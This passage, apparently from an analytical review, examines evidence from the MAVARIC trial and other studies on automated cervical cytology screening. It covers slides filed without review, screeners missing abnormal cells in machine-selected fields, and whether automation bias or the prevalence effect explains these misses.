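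The table also shows that the low rate of missed disease applies only to the cut-off that the manufacturer chose. If a laboratory left group 5 unread as well, the unread share of routine slides would rise from 22% to 39%, and the share of CIN2+ missed would rise from 0.9% to 5%. If it also left group 4 unread, it would skip 55% of routine slides and miss 10% of CIN2+ cases.

### Other tests of the ranking

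Earlier studies, several of which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, found a varying share of serious disease in the top group (group 1), but little or none in the slides the machine passed (No Further Review). Parker, Foti and Wilbur (2004), whose work the manufacturer sponsored, found 58% of high-grade slides in group 1 and none among the passed slides. Vassilakos, Carrel and colleagues (2002) studied 8,688 liquid-based samples and found 85% of high-grade slides in group 1 and none in groups 4 and 5 or among the passed slides, although the machine had passed 5.8% of the low-grade slides.

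An Australian-style comparison of error rates can mislead when studies define an error differently.

The Australian team, Stevens, Milne and colleagues (2004), counted any smear that looked abnormal to their reviewers, whether or not the woman had CIN2+. By that standard, the machine was wrong about 11 of the 986 slides it passed, or one in 90. In Manchester, 99 of the 4,569 passed slides had an abnormal final report, or one in 46, which is a higher rate even though Manchester's CIN2+ result looks far better. Nearly all of the 99 were low-grade or borderline, and only four were high-grade.

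### What a quick second look added

In MAVARIC, the slides that the machine passed went straight to rapid review, a check of about 90 seconds that British laboratories usually used as a second look at negative slides. The reviewer could see that the machine had passed the slide, because the laboratory had recorded the automated result on the sheet the reviewer received.

After this step, 4,495 of the 4,569 slides were still classed as negative, 45 were now classed as "inadequate" (unfit to report) and 29 as abnormal. Nine of the ten CIN2+ slides were still classed as negative, including the early cancer, the glandular lesion and both cases of CIN3.

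Kitchener and colleagues give two accounts of the tenth. In their text, rapid reviewers queried 26 slides, and the worst disease among those women was CIN1. In their table of outcomes, one woman whose slide result changed had CIN2. The table combines changes from "rapid review or repeated processing", so the laboratory may have changed her result after running the slide through the machine again. This would also explain why the table has three more abnormal slides than the text.

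It doesn't resolve everything, because all 12 women with CIN1 in the table had slides that stayed negative. The text also refers to 4,910 passed slides, not 4,569, so it may describe a larger set that includes slides whose detailed rankings were later lost. Either way, rapid review found at most one of the ten CIN2+ cases and none of the four most serious ones.

Reviewing the passed slides at 90 seconds each would have taken about 114 hours. The trial's cost analysis counts the same number of CIN2+ cases for FocalPoint whether or not rapid review follows, though rapid review raises the cost from £5.01 to £5.18 a slide.

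Full manual reading did better. The researchers re-examined CIN2+ cases that the manual readers had flagged and the automated process had missed, and six were slides that FocalPoint had passed. So a thorough reader could see something suspicious on several slides that both the machine and the rapid reviewer had passed.

Reading every passed slide in full may be worth the money. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that it would cost about £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ found, less than the average of £2,838 per case for manual screening. They did not repeat the calculation for routine slides alone, where the cost per case would probably be much higher because so few cases remain to be found.

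A much larger study of rapid review produced a more favorable estimate. In *Quality control of the AutoPap screening system employed as a primary screening device*, Bulgaresi, Cariaggi and colleagues (2006) had people quickly review 24,503 slides that AutoPap had passed. They found only 31 slides, or one in 790, with changes suggesting a precancerous lesion or worse. From the follow-up of women with suspicious slides, they estimated that 99.99% of the passed slides were truly negative.

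That percentage would be high even for a poor machine, because most women are healthy. Only 1.3% of routine slides in Manchester came from women with known CIN2+, so a machine that passed slides at random would have been right 98.7% of the time. The Italian estimate also depends on what the rapid reviewers noticed, and only 52% of the women the laboratory asked to have another smear had one. If the reviewers overlooked nine cases in ten, as reviewers did in Manchester, the true rate of missed disease would be nearer to one in 1,000 than one in 10,000.

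### Disease that no reader found

Researchers usually learn that a passed slide was a mistake only if somebody calls it abnormal. In MAVARIC, women went for colposcopy if either reading was high-grade, or if either was low-grade and they tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Women whose readings were both negative went back to routine screening, and nobody checked whether they had disease unless they were already attending a colposcopy clinic.

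This creates verification bias, which arises when the tests under study determine who gets the definitive examination. The two known cases among routine passed slides are therefore a minimum. The total of 222 is also too low, since manual readers miss disease in every risk group. The 0.9% share would be about right if they missed the same proportion of disease in passed slides as elsewhere.

Manual readers probably miss a larger share of the disease in the passed slides. A slide with only a few pale abnormal cells is difficult for both the machine and a person, so the cases that FocalPoint passes are likely to be harder than average. Suppose manual readers detect 80% of the disease in the five review groups, close to the sensitivity that Kitchener and colleagues assume for manual reading, but only 25% in the passed slides. There would then be eight cases in the passed slides instead of the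 two known ones, and 275 in the review groups instead of 220. The passed slides' share of all disease would rise from 0.9% to 2.8%, or one case for every 470 passed slides. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the machine would do far better than chance, but it would no longer meet the claim that this share is less than 1%.

Screeners also had one fewer chance to find disease in the passed slides, because they read the slides in the review groups both manually and with FocalPoint's help. This matters less, because across the whole trial only 31 of 707 CIN2+ cases were found solely through the automated reading.

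### What happened to the women later

Follow-up can reveal cases that the original readers missed. Troni, Cariaggi and colleagues (2007) followed 33,646 women whose first smear had been negative. The laboratory had randomly assigned about 30% of them to manual reading and the rest to AutoPap. Among the 30,658 who returned for another smear, the rate of CIN2+ did not differ significantly between the two groups. The method of reading the second smear did not depend on how the first had been read, which makes the comparison fairer. However, according to Kitchener and colleagues' summary, the study compared the whole AutoPap group with the whole manual group. People had read many of the slides in the AutoPap group, so the comparison could easily miss a modest excess of disease among women whose slides nobody had read.

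The Welsh CAESAR study, reported in *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (Nuttall, Hillier and colleagues, 2019), compared 8,130 women whose slides FocalPoint had passed with 93,473 whose slides a screener had read as negative. CIN2+ was less common in the FocalPoint group within two years (p = 0.043) and within three years (p = 0.027). The FocalPoint group's rate of precancer was about half that of the manually screened group, while the rates of cancer were similar.

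This doesn't mean that FocalPoint would do better than a person on the same slides, because the machine had selected the slides that looked safest, while the manual group included every negative slide, however difficult. The comparison is still useful to a screening programme because it suggests that a woman with a passed slide is at least as safe as a woman with an ordinary negative result. Wales invited women for screening every three years, so many had probably not been tested again by the two-year count, and some disease in both groups would have gone unnoticed. As in the Utrecht study, some of the disease that was found may have developed after the smear.

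Most importantly, both groups in the Welsh study had also had a negative quality-control screen. The good results therefore apply to slides that passed both FocalPoint and a further check, and do not directly test filing slides after the machine's reading alone.

### Filing a slide unread and looking at it again

Much of the evidence for leaving slides unread comes from slides that people examined. In Manchester, staff gave the passed slides both a rapid review and a full manual reading, and the Italian reviewers looked at all 24,503 slides passed in their study. Researchers can still use these studies to estimate how much disease would go undetected if nobody read the passed slides, provided they count everything that people found afterwards as a miss by the machine.

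A laboratory that files slides unread accepts the machine's error rate, which it can estimate by having a random sample read in full. Asking someone to look again helps only if that person can find what the machine missed. In Manchester, a person signed off the result, but the second look found hardly anything the machine had missed. Anyone who assumed that two independent checks had cleared those slides would have greatly overestimated how reliable the results were.

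The trial cannot show whether the reviewers found less because they knew the machine had passed the slides, which would be automation bias. They also had only 90 seconds, the abnormal cells may have been scarce, and only about one slide in 457 came from a woman with known CIN2+. The manual readers who found more did not know the machine's result, but they also had more time. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same slides and the same time, and tell only one group what the machine had decided.

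The NHS programme accepted the category after MAVARIC. LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples* reported the approval, and Trinity College Dublin's *Improvement Potential of Computer Assisted Screening Technology* dates the category's introduction to 2013.

By then the Welsh researchers had discovered that the category could go wrong in a way these averages would not reveal. Nuttall (2018), in *An evaluation of the quality of improvement potential of computer assisted screening*, reports that the No Further Review function behaved in a way not seen before, which led the manufacturer to revise its procedures for operating, calibrating and monitoring the machine. The NHS guidance included the new calibration procedure. A badly calibrated machine could start passing the wrong slides, and a laboratory that never looked at the passed slides might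 not find out until women returned with disease.

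## Did screeners miss abnormal cells that the machine had shown them?

Most slides still went to a screener, who looked at the ten or 22 fields that the machine had chosen. A miss at this stage could be a location error or an interpretation error. MAVARIC, the Manchester trial, provides the best evidence on which was more common, because its researchers re-examined the same fields in the missed cases.

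### How the Manchester trial worked

Between March 2006 and February 2009, the Manchester Cytology Centre entered 72,837 samples in the trial. Its staff read 24,566 of them only manually, and 48,271 both manually and with machine guidance. The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *A comparison of automated technology and manual cervical screening* (2005), gives the original target as 100,000 women. Recruitment was slow, so the team reduced the manual-only group and kept the double-read group close to its planned size.

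In the double-read group, a screener first read the slide with guidance and a colleague gave it a rapid review. A coordinator then removed the results sheet and returned the slide to the laboratory's routine work for a manual reading. Both methods were therefore tested on the same cells, which was not true of several other trials.

The manual readers were not supposed to know which slides had already had a guided reading. Screeners normally mark abnormal cells on the glass with a pen, so Kitchener and colleagues removed the pen from the ThinPrep guided microscopes. The ThinPrep machine needs a darker stain than usual, so the laboratory used that stain on every ThinPrep slide. The manual-only slides acted as decoys and let the team check whether readers treated the double-read slides like any others. It seems they did, since manual readers called 5.48% of routine slides abnormal in the double-read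 group and 5.52% in the manual-only group.

The more abnormal reading decided the woman's care, so the trial could count disease that only one method had picked up. The pathologists who graded the tissue knew how abnormal the smear had looked but not which arm of the trial it came from. The team had decided in advance that guidance would be acceptable if it lowered sensitivity by less than five percentage points.

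### How many cases each method found

The double-read group contained 707 known cases of CIN2+. In the table, "positive" means that the reading, combined with an HPV test if the smear was low-grade, would have led to colposcopy.

| | Guided reading positive | Guided reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Guided reading found 577 + 31 = 608 cases and manual reading found 577 + 83 = 660. The relative sensitivity was 608/660, or 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The summary of the trial's full report misprints the lower limit as 0.85, but it is 0.89 in the results table and in the trial's journal article, *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues. For CIN3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99).

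Few women with two negative readings had colposcopy, so the 16 cases both methods missed are a minimum, and nobody can calculate either method's true sensitivity from this trial. The team took from earlier research an estimate that manual reading detects 79% of disease. If that is right, guided reading's sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower, more than the five-point limit. The effect on cancer would be smaller, since women come back for further tests. The team's model predicted 72 cancers over the lifetimes of 10,000 women with guided reading and 69 with manual reading.

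Guided reading also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1,218 women who did not have CIN2+, compared with 1,478 for manual reading. That is five fewer false alarms for each of the 52 cases it lost, so part of the difference was that guided screeners were less likely to call a slide abnormal. At the first reading they called 5.3% of slides borderline or mild, compared with 7.5% for the manual readers.

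At least some of the abnormalities that only the manual readers reported were real. Staff tested many of the disputed slides for HPV. Of the 731 slides with a valid test that the guided process had finally called negative, 325 (44%) were positive, while Kitchener and colleagues expected about 15% among women whose smears were truly negative. Some of the missed disease was also far from borderline, since 29 of the 83 cases that only manual reading found had a high-grade manual result.

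Two features of the trial probably made the gap look slightly smaller than it was. The machines failed to process 1,721 slides (3.6%), and for these the team used the manual result in both columns. The guided results also include the rapid review. Of the slides with a final high-grade guided result, 21 had been negative at the first guided reading, compared with 15 for manual reading.

The trial doesn't show whether guided screeners graded disease too low, as some PAPNET readers did. When both methods found a slide abnormal, the team assumed that the same senior staff would have settled the grade and gave both readings the same final result. The misses counted against guided screening are almost entirely slides that the screener passed as negative or that FocalPoint filed without anyone reading them.

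### What the reviewers saw in the missed fields

Two pathologists and the laboratory coordinator re-examined the CIN2+ cases on which the methods had disagreed. They looked at the fields the machine had chosen, without knowing what either reader had reported, and decided each case by majority.

The reviewers were able to review 61 of the 83 guided misses. In 46 of them (75%), the fields contained abnormal cells that the screener had not recognised. In the other 15, the reviewers saw nothing abnormal in the fields and recorded a location error. Six of those 15 were slides that FocalPoint had put in No Further Review, so no screener had looked at their fields. Excluding these six leaves 55 misses in which a screener did look, and the fields contained abnormal cells in 46 of them (84%).

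Even if the machine had failed to show the abnormal cells in all 22 cases missing from the review, interpretation errors would still account for most of the 83 misses (46, or 55%). Of those 22 cases, the laboratory had already signed off 15 on the FocalPoint system and couldn't reopen them, the ThinPrep machine couldn't read the label on one, and six were still outstanding.

A more serious weakness is that every slide in the review came from a woman with CIN2+. The team mixed in ten slides that both methods had called abnormal, so that the reviewers couldn't tell which slides were in dispute, but it describes no slides from healthy women. Such slides would have shown how often the reviewers called normal fields abnormal. People who expect disease are more likely to see it in a doubtful cell, so the figure of 46 is probably somewhat too high. However, the manual readers had independently called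 17 of those 46 slides high-grade.

The reviewers also classed all 31 manual misses as interpretation errors. Almost no other classification was possible, because no machine had chosen where the manual readers should look and the guided screener had already found something abnormal on each slide. Still, the misses show that people who can see the whole slide also overlook visible disease. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, a review, describes a pooled analysis in which experts re-examined 655 negative slides and reclassified 340 as abnormal. Other researchers found much lower rates, from 5% to 15%.

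Halford and colleagues, who had earlier studied PAPNET, did a similar exercise with the ThinPrep system. According to Kitchener and colleagues' summary, 31 of 37 guided misses (84%) had abnormal cells in the fields, the same percentage as in Manchester when the unread slides are excluded. In most of the 31, the abnormal cells appeared in only five of the 22 fields.

### Putting the figures into the detection formula

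These results allow only a rough, illustrative estimate of how many cases each step missed, because the trial did not measure the steps directly. The estimate treats the 691 cases that at least one method found as if they were all the women with abnormal cells on their slides, and assumes that the 22 unreviewed misses would have divided in the same way as the 61 reviewed ones. On those assumptions, the machine did not show the abnormal cells in about 20 of the 83 guided misses and did show them in about 63.

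share of cases shown = (691 − 20) / 691 = 0.97

share recognised once shown = 608 / 671 = 0.91

Multiplying these figures gives 0.88, the share of the 691 cases that guided reading found. The figure for "shown" combines the first two terms of the formula, because it counts the slides that FocalPoint filed unread as not shown. Manual reading found 660 of the same 691 cases, or 0.96.

Better recognition by the screeners could have closed the gap between guided and manual reading, but a better search by the machine would not have been enough on its own. If the screeners had recognised the abnormal cells in every case where the machine showed them, guided reading would have found 671 cases, 11 more than manual reading. If the machine had shown the abnormal cells in every case and the screeners had still recognised them in 91% of cases, guided reading would have found about 626, 34 fewer than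 manual reading.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the unreviewed slides. If the machine had failed to show the abnormal cells on all 22, it would have shown them in 95% of cases, and the screeners would have recognised 93% of those. A perfect machine would then have brought the total to about 642, still short of 660.

The percentages are less certain. The calculation leaves out disease that both methods missed, so the true rates must be lower. It also assumes that whenever guided reading found a case, the abnormal cells had been in the fields, which was probably not always true. Finally, it relies on the reviewers' judgement, and some of the 46 errors they attributed to interpretation may have involved fields that most screeners would reasonably pass.

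### Why screeners passed over cells in front of them

The Manchester reviewers looked again at 39 of the slides on which the guided screener had missed cells in the fields, and tried to work out why.

| Likely reason for the miss | Slides |
|---|---|
| Very few cells in the fields | 9 |
| Abnormal cells at the edge of a field | 7 |
| Dense groups of dark cells | 6 |
| Inflammatory cells | 3 |
| Abnormality difficult to grade | 2 |
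| Pale cells, small cells or blood (one slide each) | 3 |
| No reason found | 9 |

Many of these slides would be difficult to screen by any method. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes a study of ordinary screening in which 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears that readers had correctly called abnormal.

Guidance makes abnormal cells at the edge of the field easier to miss. A manual reader moves across the slide in overlapping steps, so a cell at the edge of one view appears nearer the middle of the next. The guided microscope jumps between separate fields, so the screener may get only one look at a cell in the corner. Halford and colleagues also noticed this problem in the misses they studied.

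A screener who jumps between fields also sees less context. A dense group of dark cells can be harmless, and a screener often judges it partly by comparing it with the rest of the slide. Kitchener and colleagues thought that crowding and inflammation were harder to interpret when the screener had seen only 10 or 22 small areas.

Guided screeners also had fewer chances to notice the disease. Suppose a screener has an even chance of recognising the abnormality each time it comes into view. If it appears in three of the machine's fields, a guided screener will notice it 87.5% of the time. If it appears in five places on the whole slide, a manual reader will notice it about 97% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, because a screener who misjudges a type of cell once may well misjudge it again. But the example shows how guided reading could miss more disease even if screeners judged each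 cell as well as before.

Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because disagreements between the two methods were spread evenly over the three years. The screeners found guided work more monotonous, which may have made them less alert. On the nine slides with no apparent reason for the miss, all from the ThinPrep system, the reviewers saw nothing in the fields that should have hidden the abnormal cells.

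Some of the shortfall may have come from the trial itself. Only five screeners were doing the guided reading when the team surveyed them near the end, while a large pool of staff read slides manually, so one or two people's habits could have affected the guided results a lot. The guided screeners presumably also knew that someone would read every slide in full after them and that the worse result would count. They might have been more careful in routine use, where a slide would get only a rapid review afterwards.

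### Trials that compared two kinds of slide

Several other studies found that guided screening did as well as manual reading or better. In one of the largest, *Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager*, Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues (2007) compared 55,164 pairs of slides at a Sydney laboratory. Among pairs in which only one slide had a result of CIN1 or worse, guided reading had flagged 133 cases of biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease and manual reading had flagged 62.

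Guided screening therefore found 1.29 more cases per 1,000 women, whereas in Manchester it found 1.08 fewer. Both differences are too large to be due to chance, so the two studies must have differed in some way.

The most obvious difference is that the Sydney study used a different slide for each reading method. The doctor first made a conventional smear, then rinsed the remaining cells into fluid for a liquid-based slide. People read the conventional smear manually and the liquid-based slide with guidance. This "split sample" design changes both the slide and the reading method, so it cannot show which one caused the difference in results.

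The split could bias the result in either direction. The liquid-based slides were made only from leftover material, which should have put guidance at a disadvantage. But they were also cleaner, and the laboratory rejected only 1.8% of them, compared with 3.1% of the conventional smears. MSAC's *Automation-assisted and liquid-based cytology for cervical cancer screening* (2009), an assessment for the Australian government, concluded that it was unclear whether the gains came from the slides, the machine or both.

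Another Australian study separated the effect of guidance from that of the liquid-based slides. In *A three-armed trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System*, Roberts and colleagues (2007) used 11,416 pairs of routine slides, each made up of a conventional smear and a liquid-based slide. People read the conventional smear, and read the liquid-based slide twice, once manually and once with guidance. According to Kitchener and colleagues' summary, they missed 28 cases on the conventional smears, nine on the liquid-based slides without guidance and 14 on the same slides with it. Comparing only the conventional smears with the guided slides would have suggested that guidance halved the number of misses.

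On the liquid-based slides alone, sensitivity for biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease was 81.1% with guidance and 86.8% without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the ratio, 0.93, is almost the same as in Manchester, so the study gives no reason to think the Manchester result was due to chance.

Better slides may not account for the whole Sydney result. MSAC also cites a meta-analysis in which liquid-based slides were no more sensitive than conventional smears in general, with a ratio of 1.05 at the high-grade threshold (interval 0.95 to 1.16). But Roberts and colleagues found significantly more disease on liquid-based slides, so the benefit probably varies with how well a laboratory's conventional smears are made.

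Halford and colleagues also compared guided liquid-based slides with manually read conventional smears. Among 1,083 biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesions, readers called 96.0% at least atypical on the guided slides and 91.6% on the conventional smears. In the same study, 31 of 37 guided misses had abnormal cells in the fields the machine had shown. So guidance can outperform the method it replaces even when most of its misses come from people not recognising abnormal cells they were shown.

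### Laboratories before and after the machine arrived

Other researchers compared a laboratory's results before and after it introduced the ThinPrep system. Kitchener and colleagues list several such studies, all with large increases in high-grade results: 38% (Lozano), 42% (Miller and colleagues), 54% (Papillo and colleagues) and 70% (Pacheco and colleagues).

These increases look too big to come from better detection alone. If manual reading already finds 79% of disease, even a perfect method could find only 27% more. Manual reading may have been worse in these laboratories, but other things could have changed too. The women screened in one period may have had more disease than women screened in the other. Training for the new system could have reminded staff what to look for, or led them to give a higher grade to slides they used to call low-grade. The ThinPrep machine needs its own darker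 stain, so installing the machine often also changed how every cell looked. In Manchester, the manual readers also had the benefit of the new stain.

The extra results were not necessarily false alarms. In Lozano's study, 83% of high-grade reports proved to be CIN2+ with guidance and 84% without it. These figures are consistent with a real increase in detection, but equally consistent with more disease among the women or more accurate grading of disease the laboratory was already finding.

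### Trials that judged disease from the smear

Biscotti and colleagues avoided both of these problems. The same staff read 9,550 liquid-based slides manually and then, 48 days later, with the ThinPrep system. Sensitivity for high-grade or worse changes was 79.9% with guidance and 74.1% without it, while for low-grade or worse changes it was nearly the same (79.2% and 79.7%). The guided reading always came second, so remembering difficult slides could have helped the staff, though 48 days is a fairly long gap. The manufacturer, Cytyc, sponsored the study.

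Wilbur and colleagues found a much larger benefit for FocalPoint GS. On 12,313 slides, readers' sensitivity for high-grade changes was 85.3% with guidance and 65.7% without it. Specificity fell by 2.6 percentage points, so guided readers were also more likely to call a slide abnormal. In Manchester, guidance had the opposite effect.

In both studies, experts re-examined the slides to decide which were abnormal, whereas MAVARIC relied mainly on tissue samples. An expert panel can confirm that a smear looks high-grade, but some high-grade smears come from women without CIN2+, and many women with CIN2+ have smears that look only borderline or mild. In Manchester, 54 of the 83 cases missed with guidance had a low-grade manual result, so most of the shortfall would not have shown up in a trial that counted only high-grade smears.

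The Scottish trial of about 110,000 samples had the same limitation. Six laboratories took part, and the researchers randomly assigned each sample to manual reading or the ThinPrep system. High-grade results made up 1.45% of the guided samples and 1.38% of the manual ones (p = 0.512). That result is compatible with anything from about 10% fewer high-grade results with guidance to about 20% more, so the trial could have missed a shortfall as large as Manchester's.

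The Scottish team defined sensitivity as the share of all abnormal slides found by the laboratory, including through rapid review and other checks, that the first reader caught. It was 91.8% with guidance and 93.7% without it. This measure excludes disease that everyone missed, and the researchers could not find it by comparing the two methods because no slide was read both ways.

Still, the Scottish results give good reason to doubt that guidance always makes screeners miss more. Scottish screeners called slightly more slides low-grade with guidance (7.9%) than without it (7.5%). In Manchester, the final figures were 4.2% with guidance and 5.5% without. The choice of endpoint cannot explain this difference, because both sets of figures are counts of what the laboratories reported. The Scottish figures also come from six laboratories, so they depend less on the habits of a few people.

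### How good was the manual reading?

A guided system can look good because the manual readers in the comparison did badly. Wilbur's manual readers detected only 65.7% of high-grade changes. Manchester's manual readers averaged a moderate 40 to 42 slides a day. Stein, Fregnani and colleagues (2015), in *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system*, cite an analysis of three large trials which concluded that manual readers must read no more than 41 slides a day to perform acceptably compared with guided screening.

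Stein and colleagues' own results, from a Brazilian cancer hospital, were similar for manual and guided reading. Staff read slides from 8,967 women who had never had pelvic radiotherapy, first manually and about a year later with guidance from FocalPoint GS. Biopsies found CIN2+ in 131 women with an abnormal manual result and 126 with an abnormal guided result, a ratio of 0.96. The comparison favours manual reading, because doctors had only the manual result when they decided whom to biopsy. Biopsies could therefore confirm little of the disease that only guided reading had found, so the two methods may have been even closer than the ratio suggests.

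## Do these studies show automation bias?

The trials of guided screening counted misses and false alarms, but automation bias is only one possible cause of these errors. A study can test for it by comparing people's decisions when the machine is wrong with their decisions on the same cases without the machine. Between 1999 and 2009, reviewers in four countries assessed the literature on these machines for their governments, so their reports are a good place to look for such a comparison.

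### What the official reviews counted

The US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) published *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* in January 1999. A team at Duke University looked for studies that had checked smear results against colposcopy or a tissue sample. Of 939 papers, 86 qualified, and 84 of those dealt with the ordinary Pap smear. The team then relaxed its rules to accept an expert's re-reading of the smear as the check, and found 11 studies of PAPNET and six of AutoPap. It recorded sensitivity and specificity, and modeled the cost of each extra year of life.

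According to the same report, about two-thirds of false negatives come from sampling, because the abnormal cells never reach the slide, and the rest come from errors in detecting them. Deference to the machine could therefore explain at most about a third of false negatives.

Broadstock reviewed the evidence for New Zealand in *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices* (2000) and could not reliably estimate the new machines' sensitivity or specificity. Broadstock advised against adopting them and suggested that the government look for legal ways to restrict advertising that made unsubstantiated claims. Broadstock also warned that the machines might produce more false positives, but treated this as the usual trade-off for higher sensitivity and did not examine whether readers were following the machine.

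Willis and colleagues came closest to studying the human readers. Besides accuracy, health outcomes and cost, they reviewed reproducibility, which includes whether two readers agree about the same material. Two readers may agree because both judged the cells correctly or because both followed the machine, so their agreement does not show whether they deferred to it. Only two accuracy studies, covering about 13,000 slides, met all the team's criteria, and neither tested the guided machine then on sale.

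By 2009, MSAC could still find only two eligible studies for its main question, which compared guided reading of liquid-based slides with manual reading of conventional smears. Both were of the ThinPrep system, and none were of FocalPoint. MSAC assessed accuracy, unsatisfactory slides, reading times and cost.

None of the four reviews measured screeners' deference to the machine as an outcome. This was reasonable, because a health service deciding whether to buy a machine mainly needs to know how much disease the machine and the screener find together, and that total already includes any harm from deference. Peer-reviewed research on visual perception in cytology screening was also scarce when Evered (2005) searched for it. Readers therefore have to infer any automation bias in these trials from patterns in results collected for another purpose.

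### What a selected field told the screener

Guided screeners saw selected fields on every slide, healthy or not, as with PAPNET's pictures, so selection meant only that a field was among the most suspicious on its slide. Manchester's manual readers called about 5.5% of routine slides abnormal. If each of those slides had abnormal cells in five of the 22 ThinPrep fields, only about one in 80 of the fields selected across all routine slides would contain abnormal cells.

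The machine selects cells from normal slides too, so a screener who called cells abnormal just because the machine had selected them would call almost every slide abnormal, and colleagues would notice within a day. A weaker form of commission error is more plausible, in which the machine's selection leads screeners to call doubtful cells abnormal. Guided screeners would then report more borderline and mild changes than manual readers. In Manchester they reported fewer, on 4.2% of slides compared with 5.5%.

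The detailed tables published by Kitchener and colleagues suggest that guided screeners were not calling harmless cells abnormal more often than manual readers. Staff later cleared 29% of the slides first called borderline or mild, whether the first reader was guided or manual. If guided screeners had been raising more false alarms, their colleagues should have overruled them more often. Among women with a valid HPV test, 70% of those with a final low-grade guided result had the virus, compared with 64% of those with a low-grade manual result. More false alarms should have made the guided figure lower.

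High-grade results are a small exception. Guided screeners called 630 slides high-grade at first reading, and manual screeners called 572. Staff later cleared 29 of the guided ones completely and nine of the manual ones, a difference of 20 slides out of 48,271. Some of the 29 could be commission errors, but they could also come from judging a dark clump of cells without the rest of the slide for comparison.

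Two other trials had different results from Manchester's. In the Scottish trial, guided screeners reported slightly more low-grade changes than manual readers. In Wilbur and colleagues' trial of FocalPoint GS, guidance lowered specificity slightly but raised sensitivity much more. If screeners had blindly accepted the machine's choices, specificity would have fallen sharply.

Although screeners made fewer abnormal calls, the trial can't rule out a different kind of deference. A screener might reason that if these are the 22 worst fields on the slide and none looks alarming, the slide must be normal. That reassurance would make screeners quicker to dismiss a doubtful cell, which would produce fewer false alarms and more misses, as in Manchester. But the procedure required screeners to pass a slide if nothing in the fields looked abnormal, so it would be hard to distinguish bias from following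 the rules.

### People miss more when disease is rare

Trained people also overlook visible abnormalities when no machine is involved, partly because they rarely encounter them. In laboratory experiments, people who search for rare targets miss more of them, and raise fewer false alarms, than people who search for common ones. This pattern, called the prevalence effect, suggests that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Poor vigilance and unfamiliar targets do not explain the effect.

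Psychologists tested whether experts also miss more abnormalities when they are rare by showing photographs of cells to working cytologists in Boston and South Wales. Half of the pictures were abnormal in one condition, and only 2% or 5% were in the other. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal pictures when they were common and 30% when they were rare. The Welsh group missed 27% and 42%. The groups saw different pictures, so these figures don't mean that the Boston cytologists were better.

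Both groups judged photographs of cells, as PAPNET readers did, but without advice from a machine. The experiment therefore shows that trained people can miss nearly a third of abnormal pictures, or more, without automation bias. Only about 1.3% of Manchester's routine slides came from women with known CIN2+, so disease was at least as rare for routine screeners as in the experiment, although low-grade changes gave them some other abnormalities to find.

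However, the prevalence effect cannot by itself explain why guided screeners in Manchester missed more than manual readers, because both groups read the same slides. FocalPoint's removal of low-risk slides made little difference either. Without the slides marked No Further Review, the share of routine slides with CIN2+ would have risen from about 1.3% to 1.6%, much less than the change in the experiment. A system that removed many more low-risk slides could have a real effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises this possibility for AI that sorts mammograms by risk, since radiologists may unconsciously adjust to a worklist with more cancers in it.

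The training records from Manchester fit the prevalence effect, but only loosely. On the ThinPrep system, twelve staff each read a test set of 25 slides. They graded slides too high 31 times, with one person making 12 of those errors, and too low five times. On FocalPoint GS, ten people each read 102 slides. They called normal slides abnormal 65 times and abnormal slides normal 22 times. In routine work, staff using the same two systems later reported fewer abnormalities than the manual readers. The training sets presumably held many more abnormal slides than a normal day's work, but people also tend to err towards calling a slide abnormal when they know somebody is marking them.

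AHCPR noticed a similar pattern across published studies of the Pap test, with higher estimates of sensitivity and lower estimates of specificity where disease was more common. The team suspected that this came largely from how researchers chose which women to examine further. How the readers judged the smears may also have contributed, and data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations.

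Careless reading is also hard to detect when disease is rare. Gill (2012), in a public comment to a committee that advises the US government on laboratories, describes the "false true negative", in which a screener barely looks at a healthy slide but still gets the right answer. Gill mentions one laboratory that rescreened 200,000 tests in three months and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. Gill thinks that laboratories with a culture of high output can delude themselves with such figures. People can evidently accept a colleague's negative results without checking them properly, so careless review is not specific to automation.

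### Monotony, speed and an uncomfortable microscope

The working conditions in Manchester differed between guided and manual reading, although the rarity of disease did not. When Kitchener and colleagues surveyed the five people doing guided screening, all strongly agreed that it was more monotonous than manual reading. Four disagreed that it made concentrating easier, and the fifth was neutral. None preferred the automated systems overall. Two wrote, unprompted, that the repetition could lead to tiredness and loss of concentration.

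Screeners also worked much faster with guidance, getting through 19 or 20 slides an hour compared with eight or nine without it. On the ThinPrep system, this means judging more than 400 fields an hour, nearly all of them normal. Some of the extra misses could simply be due to screeners spending less time on each slide.

If tiredness caused many of the misses, they should have become more frequent as a session went on. The trial report does not break down the misses by time of day or time at the microscope, so this cannot be checked from it. Boredom and complacency about the machine are also hard to tell apart, because both would make a screener look less closely at each field. A complacent screener should become more careful after learning that the machine makes mistakes, while a bored one probably would not, but nobody tried this.

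The survey suggests another possible cause, unrelated to trust. After finding a suspicious field, screeners had to read the whole slide, and several respondents said that doing this on the ThinPrep microscope gave them motion sickness because the slide moved continuously under the lens. They also complained that the microscope was noisy, heavy and hard to adjust. To avoid several unpleasant minutes of full review, a screener might decide that a doubtful cell is probably fine. All nine of the missed slides that the Manchester reviewers could not explain came from the ThinPrep system, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two guided systems did not differ significantly in sensitivity, so the effect is unlikely to have been large.

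### How an experiment can isolate the bias

To separate deference from these other causes, researchers can have people judge the same cases under three conditions: with correct advice from a machine, with wrong advice, and with none. Prevalence, difficulty and working conditions then stay the same while the advice changes. Two differences matter:

benefit of good advice = accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with no advice

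harm of bad advice = accuracy with no advice − accuracy with wrong advice

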